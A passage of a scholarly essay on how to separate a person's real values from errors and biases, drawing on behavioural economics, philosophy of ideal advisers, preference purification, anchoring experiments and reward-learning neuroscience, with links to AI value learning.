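| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 with probability 20 percent. The first pays €9 with probability 42 percent and the second with probability 38 percent, so the first is better on any theory based only on the chances of each prize. But someone who takes the first lottery and lands in the last column gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42 percent of 90 people chose the second lottery. Armstrong assumes that regret is evidence about a person's values, but these people may have chosen as they did because avoiding regret is itself one of their values.

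Herweg and colleagues dropped the reversed rules, which they suspected of making the sensible ones look good by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices, not only the conflicting ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up obeying the rule and endorsing it, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. About 70 percent of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify a little under half of the participants. Of these, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent broke rules only by mistake and 52 percent broke at least one on purpose.

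These figures conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's less than they seem to, because Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules and didn't test independence. The experiments are good evidence that many violations of simple rules are mistakes by people's own standards, but not that the Allais choices are. They also show how much people's verdicts depend on how they are asked. An engineer who adopted Gilboa's criterion would have to choose the gambles, the wording and the arguments, and different choices could lead the engineer to classify the same behaviour as a value instead of a fault.

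No one has tested the mug sellers this way. Each of them named only a selling price, so an experimenter would first have to get both a buying price and a selling price from the same person. Even then, that person might say, like Allais, that they see the difference and stand by it.

### The reversal test

Such a test may miss some biases because they affect the person's judgement of a choice as well as the choice itself. People tend to favour whatever they already have, and this may include their own traits. For example, Martin might have valued a sweet tooth if he had been born with one.

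Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is at or near the best possible. For most quantities that would be a remarkable coincidence, so she needs to explain it. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Their main example was human intelligence. Many people who object to raising it would be appalled by a proposal to lower it.

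We can apply the test to Martin. He would refuse a pill that gave him an ordinary liking for cake, and presumably also one that took away his pleasure in bread. He might explain that his order values plain food, not the absence of all enjoyment, which would be a good answer. If he could say only that he likes himself as he is, we might trust his endorsement a little less.

Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of good answer. Evolution may already have tuned the quantity, changing it may be costly or risky, and a change may wrong the people who exist now even if it would produce a better world. To deal with some of these, they added a *double* reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe therapy would exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear,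 and since the therapy is permanent, everyone will become more intelligent than before. Adding fresh poison to keep intelligence at its old level would be absurd. Anyone who agrees can't easily keep saying that level was the right one.

A similar story can test the mug seller. She refuses to sell her mug for $5, but then a thief takes it and her insurer pays her $5. If the mug is really worth $7 to her, she should be glad to buy another for $5. She probably wouldn't be, judging by what the buyers in the original experiment offered.

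This is good evidence that her valuation depends on her starting point, but it doesn't show that the dependence is a fault. She can reply that giving up the mug was a loss before, that giving up the $5 would be a loss now, and that she minds losses. Bostrom and Ord were asking which state of affairs is better overall, and our starting point plainly shouldn't affect the answer. The dispute here is about whether it should affect what a mug is worth to its owner, so the test needs the same normative assumption as before.

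### The true self

Other people often judge which of a person's impulses are really his. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied these judgements in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). Participants read about people who had changed, for better or worse, and said how far the new behaviour came from the person's "true self". They attributed it to the true self more when the change was for the better.

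In a second study, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes brought out the real person, and each group tended to see that person in changes that fit its own values. The third study bears on Frankfurt and Watson, who side with a person's reflective attitudes against his urges. Newman and colleagues varied whether a belief or a feeling was responsible for what someone did, and in both cases participants were more inclined to see the real person in good behaviour. If a man is attracted to other men and believes that he shouldn't be, then on Watson's theory the belief represents him better than the attraction does. Observers who judge as these participants did would pick whichever of the two they agreed with.

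Later work suggests the pattern is widespread. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found it among Americans with a low opinion of humanity, and found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

The pattern could partly reflect a sensible inference. If most people care about being good, a kind act is better evidence of what someone cares about than a cruel one. That would explain why people generally see good behaviour as coming from the true self, but it explains less well why liberals and conservatives disagree about the same man's true self.

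These experiments asked about strangers in short stories, and the results may not carry over to how people judge themselves or their friends. But the results do weaken one argument for trusting widely shared judgements about error. When many observers agree that an impulse isn't really part of someone, they may have detected something about him, or they may all disapprove of the impulse. The same goes for the people who would label regrets as genuine or not for Armstrong's learner. They might well label Nora's regret after a packet of biscuits as genuine because they think she ought to eat less sugar.

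## What the person would prefer without the error

A woman with anorexia may endorse her self-starvation, so whatever distorts her behaviour has probably distorted her opinion of it too. One remedy is to ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, paid full attention to them and had complete self-control. On this proposal, those wants are her values, and behaviour that conflicts with them is a fault even if she now approves of it.

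### Ideal advisers

The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version of the proposal in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk will make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Railton holds that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want.

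This wording is awkward because the ideal self gives advice and may not set an example worth copying. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything, so he doesn't want to see a doctor himself, but he may well want Lonnie to see one. Michael Smith, who defended a related theory of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), later made a similar point with Watson's squash player. If the player were fully rational, he would walk across the court and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that he might hit the man if he went over, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave.

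David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), held that something is a value if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. This adds a condition for trusting the desires about desires that Frankfurt described. Lewis accepted that people who met this condition might still differ in what they wanted to want, and that their values would then differ. Smith also required a person's desires to form a coherent whole, and thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

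These theories work well for errors that rest on false beliefs. Suppose a mug seller asks for $7 because she expects to miss the mug for weeks. If she learned that she would forget it by dinner, she might settle for $3. But perhaps she knows this and minds losing the mug anyway. She might then still ask for $7 if she learned every relevant fact as a seller, but only $3 if she learned the same facts as a chooser.

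### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to all of humanity. He asked what goal to give an artificial intelligence powerful enough to remake the world, and he thought people's present wishes were too ill-informed to be that goal. In his simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B.

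Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act on those wishes where the wishes agreed. He named three problems that could arise in extrapolating a person's wishes: the prediction might be very uncertain (spread), the person might want contradictory things (muddle), or the result might be so far from her present outlook that she would struggle to understand it (distance).

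Fred's case is easy because he already wants the diamond and lacks only a fact about the boxes. It is harder to say what he would want after growing up farther together with everyone else, because that depends on whom he meets and what they persuade him of. The condition that we be more the people we wish we were also relies on how we judge ourselves now, and for the woman with anorexia that judgement is part of what we wanted to correct.

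### Whether there is one ideal version

David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that an ideal adviser would need first-hand knowledge of every life the person might lead, and that nobody could combine all that knowledge. Someone raised in an Amish community may find her life satisfying partly because she has known nothing else, and an adviser who has lived other lives can't experience it that way. Erasing the adviser's memories before each life would fix this, but she would then have to recover all the memories and compare them, and it is unclear why the comparison would be reliable. Sobel also suggested that such an adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

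Martin, the man in a religious order who has never felt drawn to sweet things, has the same problem. To fully inform him about what he is missing, we would have to let him experience loving chocolate. The resulting adviser would know what chocolate is like for people who love it, but would no longer know firsthand what it is like never to have been tempted.

Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. If an adviser has to change character to appreciate every life, the person she is advising may reasonably ask why the wants of someone with a different character should count as her own. A defender who calls these changes improvements is judging which traits are better, but the theory was supposed to derive such judgements from the adviser's wants.

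Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) generalises the difficulty. "You, with full information" does not pick out one person, because you could acquire that information in many ways. Suppose an office worker finds it hard to choose between an apple and a Mars bar, and gives more weight to whichever consideration she hears first. If we taught her everything about pleasure and then everything about health, she would learn the same facts as if we had reversed the order, but she might end up with different preferences.

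Her ideal self can't settle which procedure is best, because we need a procedure to find that self, and different ideal selves may each recommend the procedure that produced them. Carlsmith concludes that people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and can choose to treat some process of reflection as authoritative. But if different processes give different answers, choosing one is partly deciding what to value, rather than discovering it.

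How much this matters depends on how often the procedures give different answers. Under nearly any of them, Lonnie should skip the milk. Their answers seem more likely to differ for snacks and mugs, where the person isn't missing any particular fact.

### Preference purification

Economists have tried to put a similar idea into practice. They traditionally measured welfare by how well people satisfied their preferences, which is difficult if those preferences change with the time of day or the wording of a question. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices without forbidding any, described bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named the attempt to reconstruct those undistorted preferences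 *preference purification*. Economists have proposed several ways to do this or something close to it.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) assumed as little as possible about the mind. In their approach, an economist records what someone chooses from each menu under various *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist regards as irrelevant to welfare. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any of these conditions.

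This ranking can't be circular. If A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, she couldn't choose any of them from a menu containing all three, but she has to choose something.

To apply the method to the mugs, we can imagine one person whose answers match the median seller and the median chooser:

| Cash on offer | Her choice as a seller | Her choice as a chooser | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.12 | Mug | Mug | Mug above cash |
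| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | Mug | Cash | None |
| More than $7.12 | Cash | Cash | Cash above mug |

If someone broke her mug, $8 would more than compensate her and $2 would not be enough. The method doesn't determine whether $5 would be enough. Observing her under more conditions can't help, because the old conflicts would remain and new ones might appear. As Infante and colleagues report, Bernheim and Rangel tell the economist "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

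They do allow the economist to discard choices made under conditions that impair a person's ability to attend to information, process it or act on it. This would help with the complicated energy tariffs. It doesn't obviously help with the mugs, because the sellers could see the mug and the price as well as the choosers could. To discard the sellers' answers, we would have to show that ownership impairs their judgement rather than simply changing what the sellers have to lose.

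With the framework of Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008), we can learn more from the same choices by modelling how people make them. They describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the *frame*, such as the order of a list. In the version suited to purification, the person has underlying preferences that don't depend on the frame, and the frame triggers a rule of thumb that affects how those preferences determine her choice.

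Suppose a diner orders pie from a menu that lists soup, pie and salad, and salad from one that lists salad, pie and soup. If she takes the first dish she considers good enough, then pie and salad are both good enough for her and soup is not, but we don't learn which of the two she likes better. If she reads only the first two dishes and takes her favourite, then she prefers salad to pie. We could compare these two rules by showing her a third menu, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that other rules would fit all her orders, and some would imply that she has the opposite preferences.

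Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker (2001) considered professionals who must decide for a client, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient who had earlier filled in a survey. If the patient's answers conflict and she can't reconsider them, the doctor must decide from the answers as they are. Bleichrodt and his colleagues fit the answers with *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of how people choose under risk. The model has a function w that turns each probability p into a decision weight w(p), and a parameter for how much more losses count than gains. They then set w(p) = p, remove the extra weight on losses, and use the rest of the fitted model to find the choice that expected utility theory recommends.

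Suppose an operation will either restore the patient's health or kill her. She said she would accept it only if the chance of success was at least 90 percent. Let death be worth 0 to her and full health 1. If we took her answer at face value, her present condition would be worth 0.90. But suppose her other answers imply that w(0.90) = 0.71, so that she responds to a 90 percent chance as if it were 71 percent. Her condition is then worth only 0.71. If the real chance of success is 80 percent, the operation has an expected value of 0.80, and the doctor should operate, though she had said she would refuse at those odds. (These numbers are invented, and leave out the correction for losses.)

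Infante and colleagues ask where the patient's error is. The survey told her the probabilities, and if you asked her what "90 percent" meant, she would not say 71. She would have made a mistake if she had tried to calculate expected utilities with the wrong numbers, but hardly anyone chooses that way. Expected utility theory approximates people's choices, not their reasoning, so a choice that departs from it need not come from a mistake in reasoning.

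They suggest a more modest description, *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment has to give each job seeker one home, although some have two and some have none. Choosing one address makes the data usable but doesn't reveal where the person really lives. A doctor could likewise use the corrected model because she needs some consistent way to decide. Bleichrodt and his colleagues sometimes defended the model in similar terms, as the best method available when decisions can't wait. That may justify using the model, but not telling the patient's family that the patient really wanted the operation.

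### The inner rational agent

More generally, Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences that do not change with context, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. Behavioural economists don't claim that people literally contain such an agent, but Infante and colleagues object that purification works only if people have a hidden capacity to form such preferences, and that psychology gives no reason to think they do.

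One of their examples is Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, in which workers picked unhealthy snacks for the following week more often if they chose in the late afternoon. A likely explanation is that hungry people imagine future hunger more vividly and focus more on whatever seems likely to satisfy hunger.

This explains both the choice of the apple and the choice of the Mars bar without treating either as correct. A purifier has to add that some particular level of attention to hunger is right. "Full attention" doesn't settle which level is right, because a worker can attend fully to the pleasure of chocolate or to her health, and neither determines how much each should count.

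Infante and colleagues test Thaler and Sunstein's definition by imagining Joe, an ordinary man who buys whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health, but he may still be unable to work out how to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent food without violating any principle of sound reasoning. His choices may therefore depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

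Even if a rational agent must always have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking wherever his reasons didn't settle one, and there is no reason to think Joe already had the ranking he made up.

Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, conscious thinking that psychologists call System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and seems to support System 1 when System 1 runs into difficulty. System 2 may not be able to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

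Self-control raises a further problem. In Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference*, a woman picks an apple over a Snickers bar when choosing a week ahead, but picks the Snickers when she can eat it at once. With complete self-control, she would stick to the apple only if the earlier choice was the one she ought to follow; if that choice was a mistake, sticking to it would be stubbornness.

### Joe at the mirror

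Hausman agreed that there are no inner rational agents but denied that purification needs them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought we could conclude that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would choose fruit if he were free of certain flaws. We need only know some ordinary facts about Joe, and he can confirm or dispute our account of him.

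Hausman was also more cautious than many economists about the role of purified preferences. He took a preference to be a person's overall judgement of how two options compare, and thought that satisfying preferences does not in itself make someone better off. He saw preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and as better evidence when people are well informed, free of distortion and thinking about their own interests.

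The rejoinder *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) fills in the story differently. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He admires resolve but thinks there is a time for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, with the cake in view, he weighs all this and buys the cake. Later, in front of a mirror and not hungry, he weighs it again and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. To say that he really prefers fruit, we have to trust Joe at the mirror over Joe in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which of the two is his true self, but his answer may depend on where we ask him.

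Hausman had also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that we often can't tell which presentation is unbiased. We can ask someone to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to her. Neither method looks biased, but for some pairs people choose one option and put a higher price on the other.

The rejoinder is convincing about Joe as described, but less so as a claim about everyone who regrets eating sugar. Nora wants to be rid of her craving. If she wants this even while she is opening a packet of biscuits, then her judgment is the same then as when she looks in the mirror, and only her behaviour differs. We can then side with her judgment without having to choose between conflicting views she holds at different times. But we still have to assume that a stable judgment is reliable, which is not true for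 the woman with anorexia.

### Coherence without an inner agent

Lukas Beck offers an account of purified preferences that needs no hidden reasoner. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. For example, if she intends to buy an apple, believes she must go to the market to get one, and believes going is up to her, rationality requires her to intend to go. It doesn't matter whether she works this out herself or a friend points it out.

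Beck takes a person's purified preferences to be those of an imaginary version of her who meets all such requirements and is otherwise as similar to her as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is his, but intends to take the cake. Replacing that last intention with one to take the fruit would make his attitudes coherent.

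One of the two main difficulties Beck admits is that the purified preferences belong to someone who doesn't exist, so it is unclear why satisfying them would benefit the real Joe. Beck answers with Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of welfare. If the purified Joe's preference for fruit is good evidence of what benefits him, it is plausibly also evidence of what benefits the real Joe, who is almost the same.

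The other difficulty is that there may be more than one way to make a person's attitudes coherent. Dropping Joe's intention to stay healthy would also make him coherent with a single change, and he would then prefer the cake. Beck points out that dropping a general aim may cause conflicts elsewhere in Joe's life, but grants that ties will often remain. He would break them with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. He also concedes that his account needs a better definition of similarity, since it is not obvious how to count attitudes or whether a deep commitment should weigh more than a passing wish.

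This answer suits an economist who wants to know what is good for Joe better than someone who wants to know what Joe values. A tie-breaker based on what is usually good for people replaces missing information about Joe with information about everyone else. It is a fairly mild normative assumption. It also doesn't help with the mugs, because changing either figure would make a person who names both $7 and $3 consistent, and there are no widely shared beliefs about how much a mug should be worth to its owner.

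Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that ties like this are a problem for purification in general. She grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but that does not tell us *which* preferences they ought to have. Suppose you are choosing between three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
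| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If you prefer whichever flat is better in more respects, you prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. An estate agent could charge you a small fee for each swap and bring you back to where you started, poorer. So you have reason to settle on a consistent ranking. But if you have never decided how much longer a train ride you would accept for more space, several rankings would fit your desires equally well. Until you settle on one, Thoma thinks there may be no fact about which flat is best for you. An economist who calculates a best flat anyway is treating your desires as more precise than they are.

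The threat of losing money in this way is a weaker reason for the mug seller to change. Infante and colleagues observe that someone who refuses every trade, whatever she owns, can't lose money through such a circle of trades. This is true even though her behaviour doesn't fit any preferences that ignore what she owns.

### Four conditions that conflict

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, a working paper subtitled "an impossibility result", identifies four axioms that economists use to get from choices to welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, give formal versions of nearly the same four. They define a *context* as a set of features that influence a person's choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare. C_γ ranks options by what the person chooses in context γ, and ≻_γ ranks them by what is better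 for her in that context. The last column of this table applies each axiom to the mug owner offered $5, who keeps the mug as a seller but takes the cash as a chooser.

| Condition | What it requires | With $5 on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | If she chooses x over y in every context, x is better for her. If she never does, x is not better. | Allows either answer |
| Choice context-independence | C_γ is the same in every context | False |
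| Normative context-independence | ≻_γ is the same in every context | One answer is right in both contexts, but it doesn't say which |
| Consumer sovereignty | C_γ = ≻_γ in every context | The mug is better for her as a seller and the cash as a chooser |

When choices don't depend on context, there is no conflict. Whatever she chooses once she chooses always, so normative individualism makes her choices and her welfare coincide, and the other conditions follow. Now suppose that her choices do vary. If normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty both held, then for any two contexts γ and γ′ we would have

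C_γ = ≻_γ = ≻_γ′ = C_γ′,

so her choices would not vary after all. The economist therefore has to give up one of these two conditions. Purification keeps normative context-independence and gives up consumer sovereignty. But the working paper finds little to justify this once behaviour depends on context, since the assumption that welfare is stable comes from the economist and not from the person's choices.

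The proof is short, and the working paper's conclusion is milder than its subtitle suggests. It concludes only that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent behaviour might be impossible. Purification may still be possible in particular cases, such as the energy tariffs. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that paradoxes about group decisions carry over to one person if we treat her as a committee with one member for each context. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. If a person has a consistent ranking of three or more options in each context, any rule that combines those rankings into one overall ranking and meets a few modest conditions must let a single context decide every strict preference. In Joe's case, his preferences at the mirror would always override his preferences in the cafeteria, or the reverse.

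Lecouteux and Mitrouchev use the conditions to compare existing methods. Bernheim and Rangel keep all four by considering only choices that don't conflict, so their method can't settle the $5 case. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who draw on Dennett's intentional stance, estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple laboratory tasks and use those estimates to judge their insurance choices. They keep normative context-independence, arguing that a laboratory has fewer distractions, and openly treat the resulting standard as the economist's own starting assumption.

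Methods that begin with a definition of welfare risk violating normative individualism. For example, under the corrected model, an operation with an 80 percent chance of success is better for the unconscious patient even if there is no situation in which she would accept it. To keep normative individualism while allowing for errors, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which they call *consumer autonomy*. They also think economists should spend less effort on defining welfare and more on explaining what counts as an error.

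### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, proposes that economists stop looking for purified preferences. Under his *opportunity criterion*, published in 2004, it is good for people to be free to get whatever they turn out to want. Roughly, you have more opportunity if you can choose everything you could before and something else as well. Sugden pictures a responsible person who treats her past and future choices as her own even when she would not make them now. She may want her future self to have the option of cake without knowing whether she will want it. He addresses his advice to citizens deciding which institutions to accept, rather than a planner deciding what is good for them.

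A student with a mug and a standing offer of $5 can go home with either. By Sugden's criterion, she is better placed than a student who can have only one of them, and we don't have to decide whether keeping the mug would be a mistake. But the criterion doesn't help the doctor with an unconscious patient, because the doctor has to make the choice herself. Nor does it help with Nora, who has every opportunity not to eat biscuits. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that it gives no clear way to distinguish a baker who puts her best cakes in the window from a supermarket that pumps in scent to change shoppers' moods.

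Thoma (2020) judged that Sugden's critique of purification is not enough reason to adopt such a radical alternative. Her later paper suggests the less drastic response of still measuring welfare by people's own interests but accepting, as Bernheim and Rangel do, that the ranking is incomplete. An economist could then say that $8 is better for the student than the mug and that $2 is worse, and leave the choice between the mug and $5 to the student.

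## What evidence from inside the brain can settle

Economists who try to remove errors from people's preferences usually work from choices and survey answers, so they have to guess which mental process caused an error. Brain scans, drugs and injuries can show more directly which process produced a choice. Kripke argued that no physical fact can identify a fault by itself. But brain evidence would still be very useful if it could settle disputed cases once people agreed on a modest assumption about which processes express values.

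### An irrelevant number

Anchoring is a good place to start because hardly anyone defends it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products. For each one, a student first said whether she would buy it for a sum in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then named the most she would pay. A random device decided which answer would count, under rules that made honesty the best policy. These are some of the average prices:

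| Product | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students' answers were orderly in another way, since more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Someone whose range for the ordinary wine runs from $5 to $30 might agree, for no particular reason, to pay $25. If she then prices the rare wine, she will name a higher figure, and her answers will look as though they came from settled preferences.

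Ignorance about the products doesn't explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. They all then named the payment they would need to hear more of it. The average was about 40 cents after the low figure and 60 cents after the high one, although everyone knew what the sound was like.

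*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* argues from the wine result that the same person could value a bottle at $10 or at $30, because social security numbers have nothing to do with taste. As with the mugs, this is an inference from differences between groups. It also doesn't explain how the number affects the price, and Ariely and colleagues deliberately took no position on that.

### Four wiring diagrams

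Armstrong thinks the route matters. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he imagines a person who prices an object X, after hearing a random number n, by the formula

H(n, X) = ¾V(X) + ¼n,

where V(X) is a valuation that ignores the number. If V(X) is $20, she will pay $18 after hearing 12 and $38 after hearing 92. Three processes in her brain contribute to the price. Need estimates how much she needs the object, Sim compares it with similar objects, and Emo registers how she feels on seeing it. Armstrong draws four diagrams of how the number might enter this system.

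In two of the diagrams, the random number enters through Need or Sim. The number has no bearing on how badly she needs a keyboard or on what other keyboards are like, so Armstrong treats its influence there as noise and anchoring as a bias. In another diagram, the number enters through Emo. Something we have just heard, such as a scream, can affect our feelings without any mistake on our part. We would also expect the number to enter here if people really enjoyed naming prices close to numbers they had recently heard. Armstrong therefore takes this wiring as weak evidence that anchoring is not a bias. He considers the remaining diagram neutral.

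The argument depends on the labels "Emo" and "Sim", yet swapping them should not change anyone's values. Armstrong answers that we would label each part by what it does in other situations. For example, a part that always retrieves memories of similar objects would be Sim. This is reasonable, but real brain regions tend to do several things at once, and a region involved in both comparison and feeling would leave it unclear whether a choice reflects a value or a fault.

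A commenter objected that looking inside adds nothing, because we could tell the four diagrams apart from outside by varying what the person sees and hears. Armstrong agreed that this would work for such clean diagrams, but it becomes much harder with a few stray connections. He hoped that behaviour and brain scans together would reveal more in practice than behaviour alone.

Armstrong does not think that brain scans remove the need for a normative assumption. His theorem with Mindermann still applies, because an algorithm is a more detailed description of a planner. To separate values from faults, we have to add a rule to what we know of the brain's wiring. One such rule is that when an irrelevant number affects a person's estimate, the effect belongs to the planner and not to the reward function. Armstrong hoped that such rules would be relatively light assumptions, but he found this one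 unsatisfactory because he could justify it only by saying that it gave the right answer about anchoring.

*Anchoring vs taste* states a rule of this kind. An agent watches a film, then pays £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, the price depends on whether a wheel in the film stopped at £0.01 or £100, and in the other, on whether the film showed nuts in the bar. Inside the agent, a "modeller" lists the facts that matter and sends them to an "assessor", which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film as input, so facts can influence it without going through the modeller. In a humanlike agent, the modeller lists the nuts but not the wheel. The rule is that key facts the modeller leaves out are irrelevant to the agent's rewards, so the wheel is a source of bias and the nuts are probably a matter of taste.

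A second agent pays the same prices, but its modeller includes the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the rule, this agent cares about the wheel, and its response to nuts is the bias. Armstrong accepts this, though he would not call such an agent human. So the rule can assign different values and biases to two agents that behave identically, because they work differently inside, which is the distinction we wanted brain evidence to provide.

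The rule would not help much with the mugs. A seller knows that she owns the mug, and she might mention it if you asked why her price was so high. Her modeller presumably passes that fact on, so the rule gives us no grounds for discarding it. But the rule also doesn't guarantee that everything the modeller passes on is a value. For example, when Nora decides whether to open the biscuits, how much she craves them may be the first thing she considers.

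*Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, a sequel with the same main title, looks for a less arbitrary rule in the person's model of herself. If she leaves out the influence of the number when she predicts her own future prices, we could treat her prediction as her own account of what she values. The evidence is better if she sometimes notices the influence and, whenever she does, arranges not to see the number, because she is then working against it, much as Nora would be if she asked a friend to hide the biscuits.

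This still relies on the person's own verdict, but we read it from her brain instead of asking her. That would help with people who lie or can't explain themselves. It wouldn't help with the woman with anorexia, whose model of herself may well represent her hunger as something foreign to her. A commenter described a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing his mind about whether he really wants it. Armstrong replied that such questions have no determinate answer in principle, though we can often make good judgements in practice.

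### Looking for values in the reward system

One part of the brain may hold a person's values. If neuroscientists could find it, the rest would be machinery for producing choices. The leading candidates for that part come from *reinforcement learning*, the study of how an agent can use rewards to learn which actions to take.

In that theory, *reward* is the immediate payoff and *value* is the total reward an agent expects from a situation onwards. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the difference with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Let V(s) be the value the mouse attaches to the sound, V(s′) the value of what follows, and r the reward. The mouse's error is

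δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

and it corrects V(s) by adding δ. (Many versions add only a fraction of it.) If the cheese gives a reward of 1 and the mouse expected nothing, δ is 1. Next time the sound alone will lead it to expect 1, and when the cheese arrives δ will be 0. The activity of some dopamine neurons follows δ closely, which is a large part of the reason that neuroscientists take the theory seriously.

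One proposal is that a person's most basic values are whatever her brain innately treats as reward. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests inferring the brain's reward functions, building the useful ones into machines, and leaving out those that lead to aggression or power-seeking. Whoever decides which ones to leave out needs a standard that the reward functions can't provide.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Butlin tests the proposal by asking whether a life with a great deal of reward would be good for the person living it. Such a life would contain food, company and little injury, and perhaps knowledge and skill, since some psychologists think that progress in learning is itself rewarding. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so electrical stimulation might provide just as much reward. It is also unclear how reward relates to pleasure, and people may have several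 reward functions or none. Butlin's test is about welfare, but the worry about stimulation applies to values too. Most people do not want a life of stimulation, and it would be odd to say they are mistaken about their own values.

Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals don't receive rewards from nature the way a player receives points in a video game. The taste of an apple is a sensation, and the animal's brain has to work out how good it is. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and much less to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that people have *setpoints*, or target states, for things like moral worth and financial security as well as for hunger and thirst. On this view, an action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the distance between a person's present state, θ, and her target, θ\*.

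This account fits Martin, who has a low target for sweetness. It applies less clearly to Nora, who seems to have one target for sugar and another for her health. De Font-Reaulx also asks how people acquire new targets. If they learn them, they must already have had some way to tell which targets were worth learning.

He himself thinks reward signals are evidence about value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Stimulating the brain is then like an optical illusion. He mentions a case in which an agent's real target is healthy eating but sugar triggers the signal, so the agent never learns the right values. Nora would describe herself this way. But to confirm her description, a scientist would need to know that her brain's target is healthy eating, because if the target were sugar, the same signal would be accurate.

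### Learned values and shards

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that values are concepts that group situations in which we have received rewards, and that these concepts come to feel good or bad in themselves. On this account, friendship can matter to someone for its own sake even if she first learned to seek it because company was rewarding.

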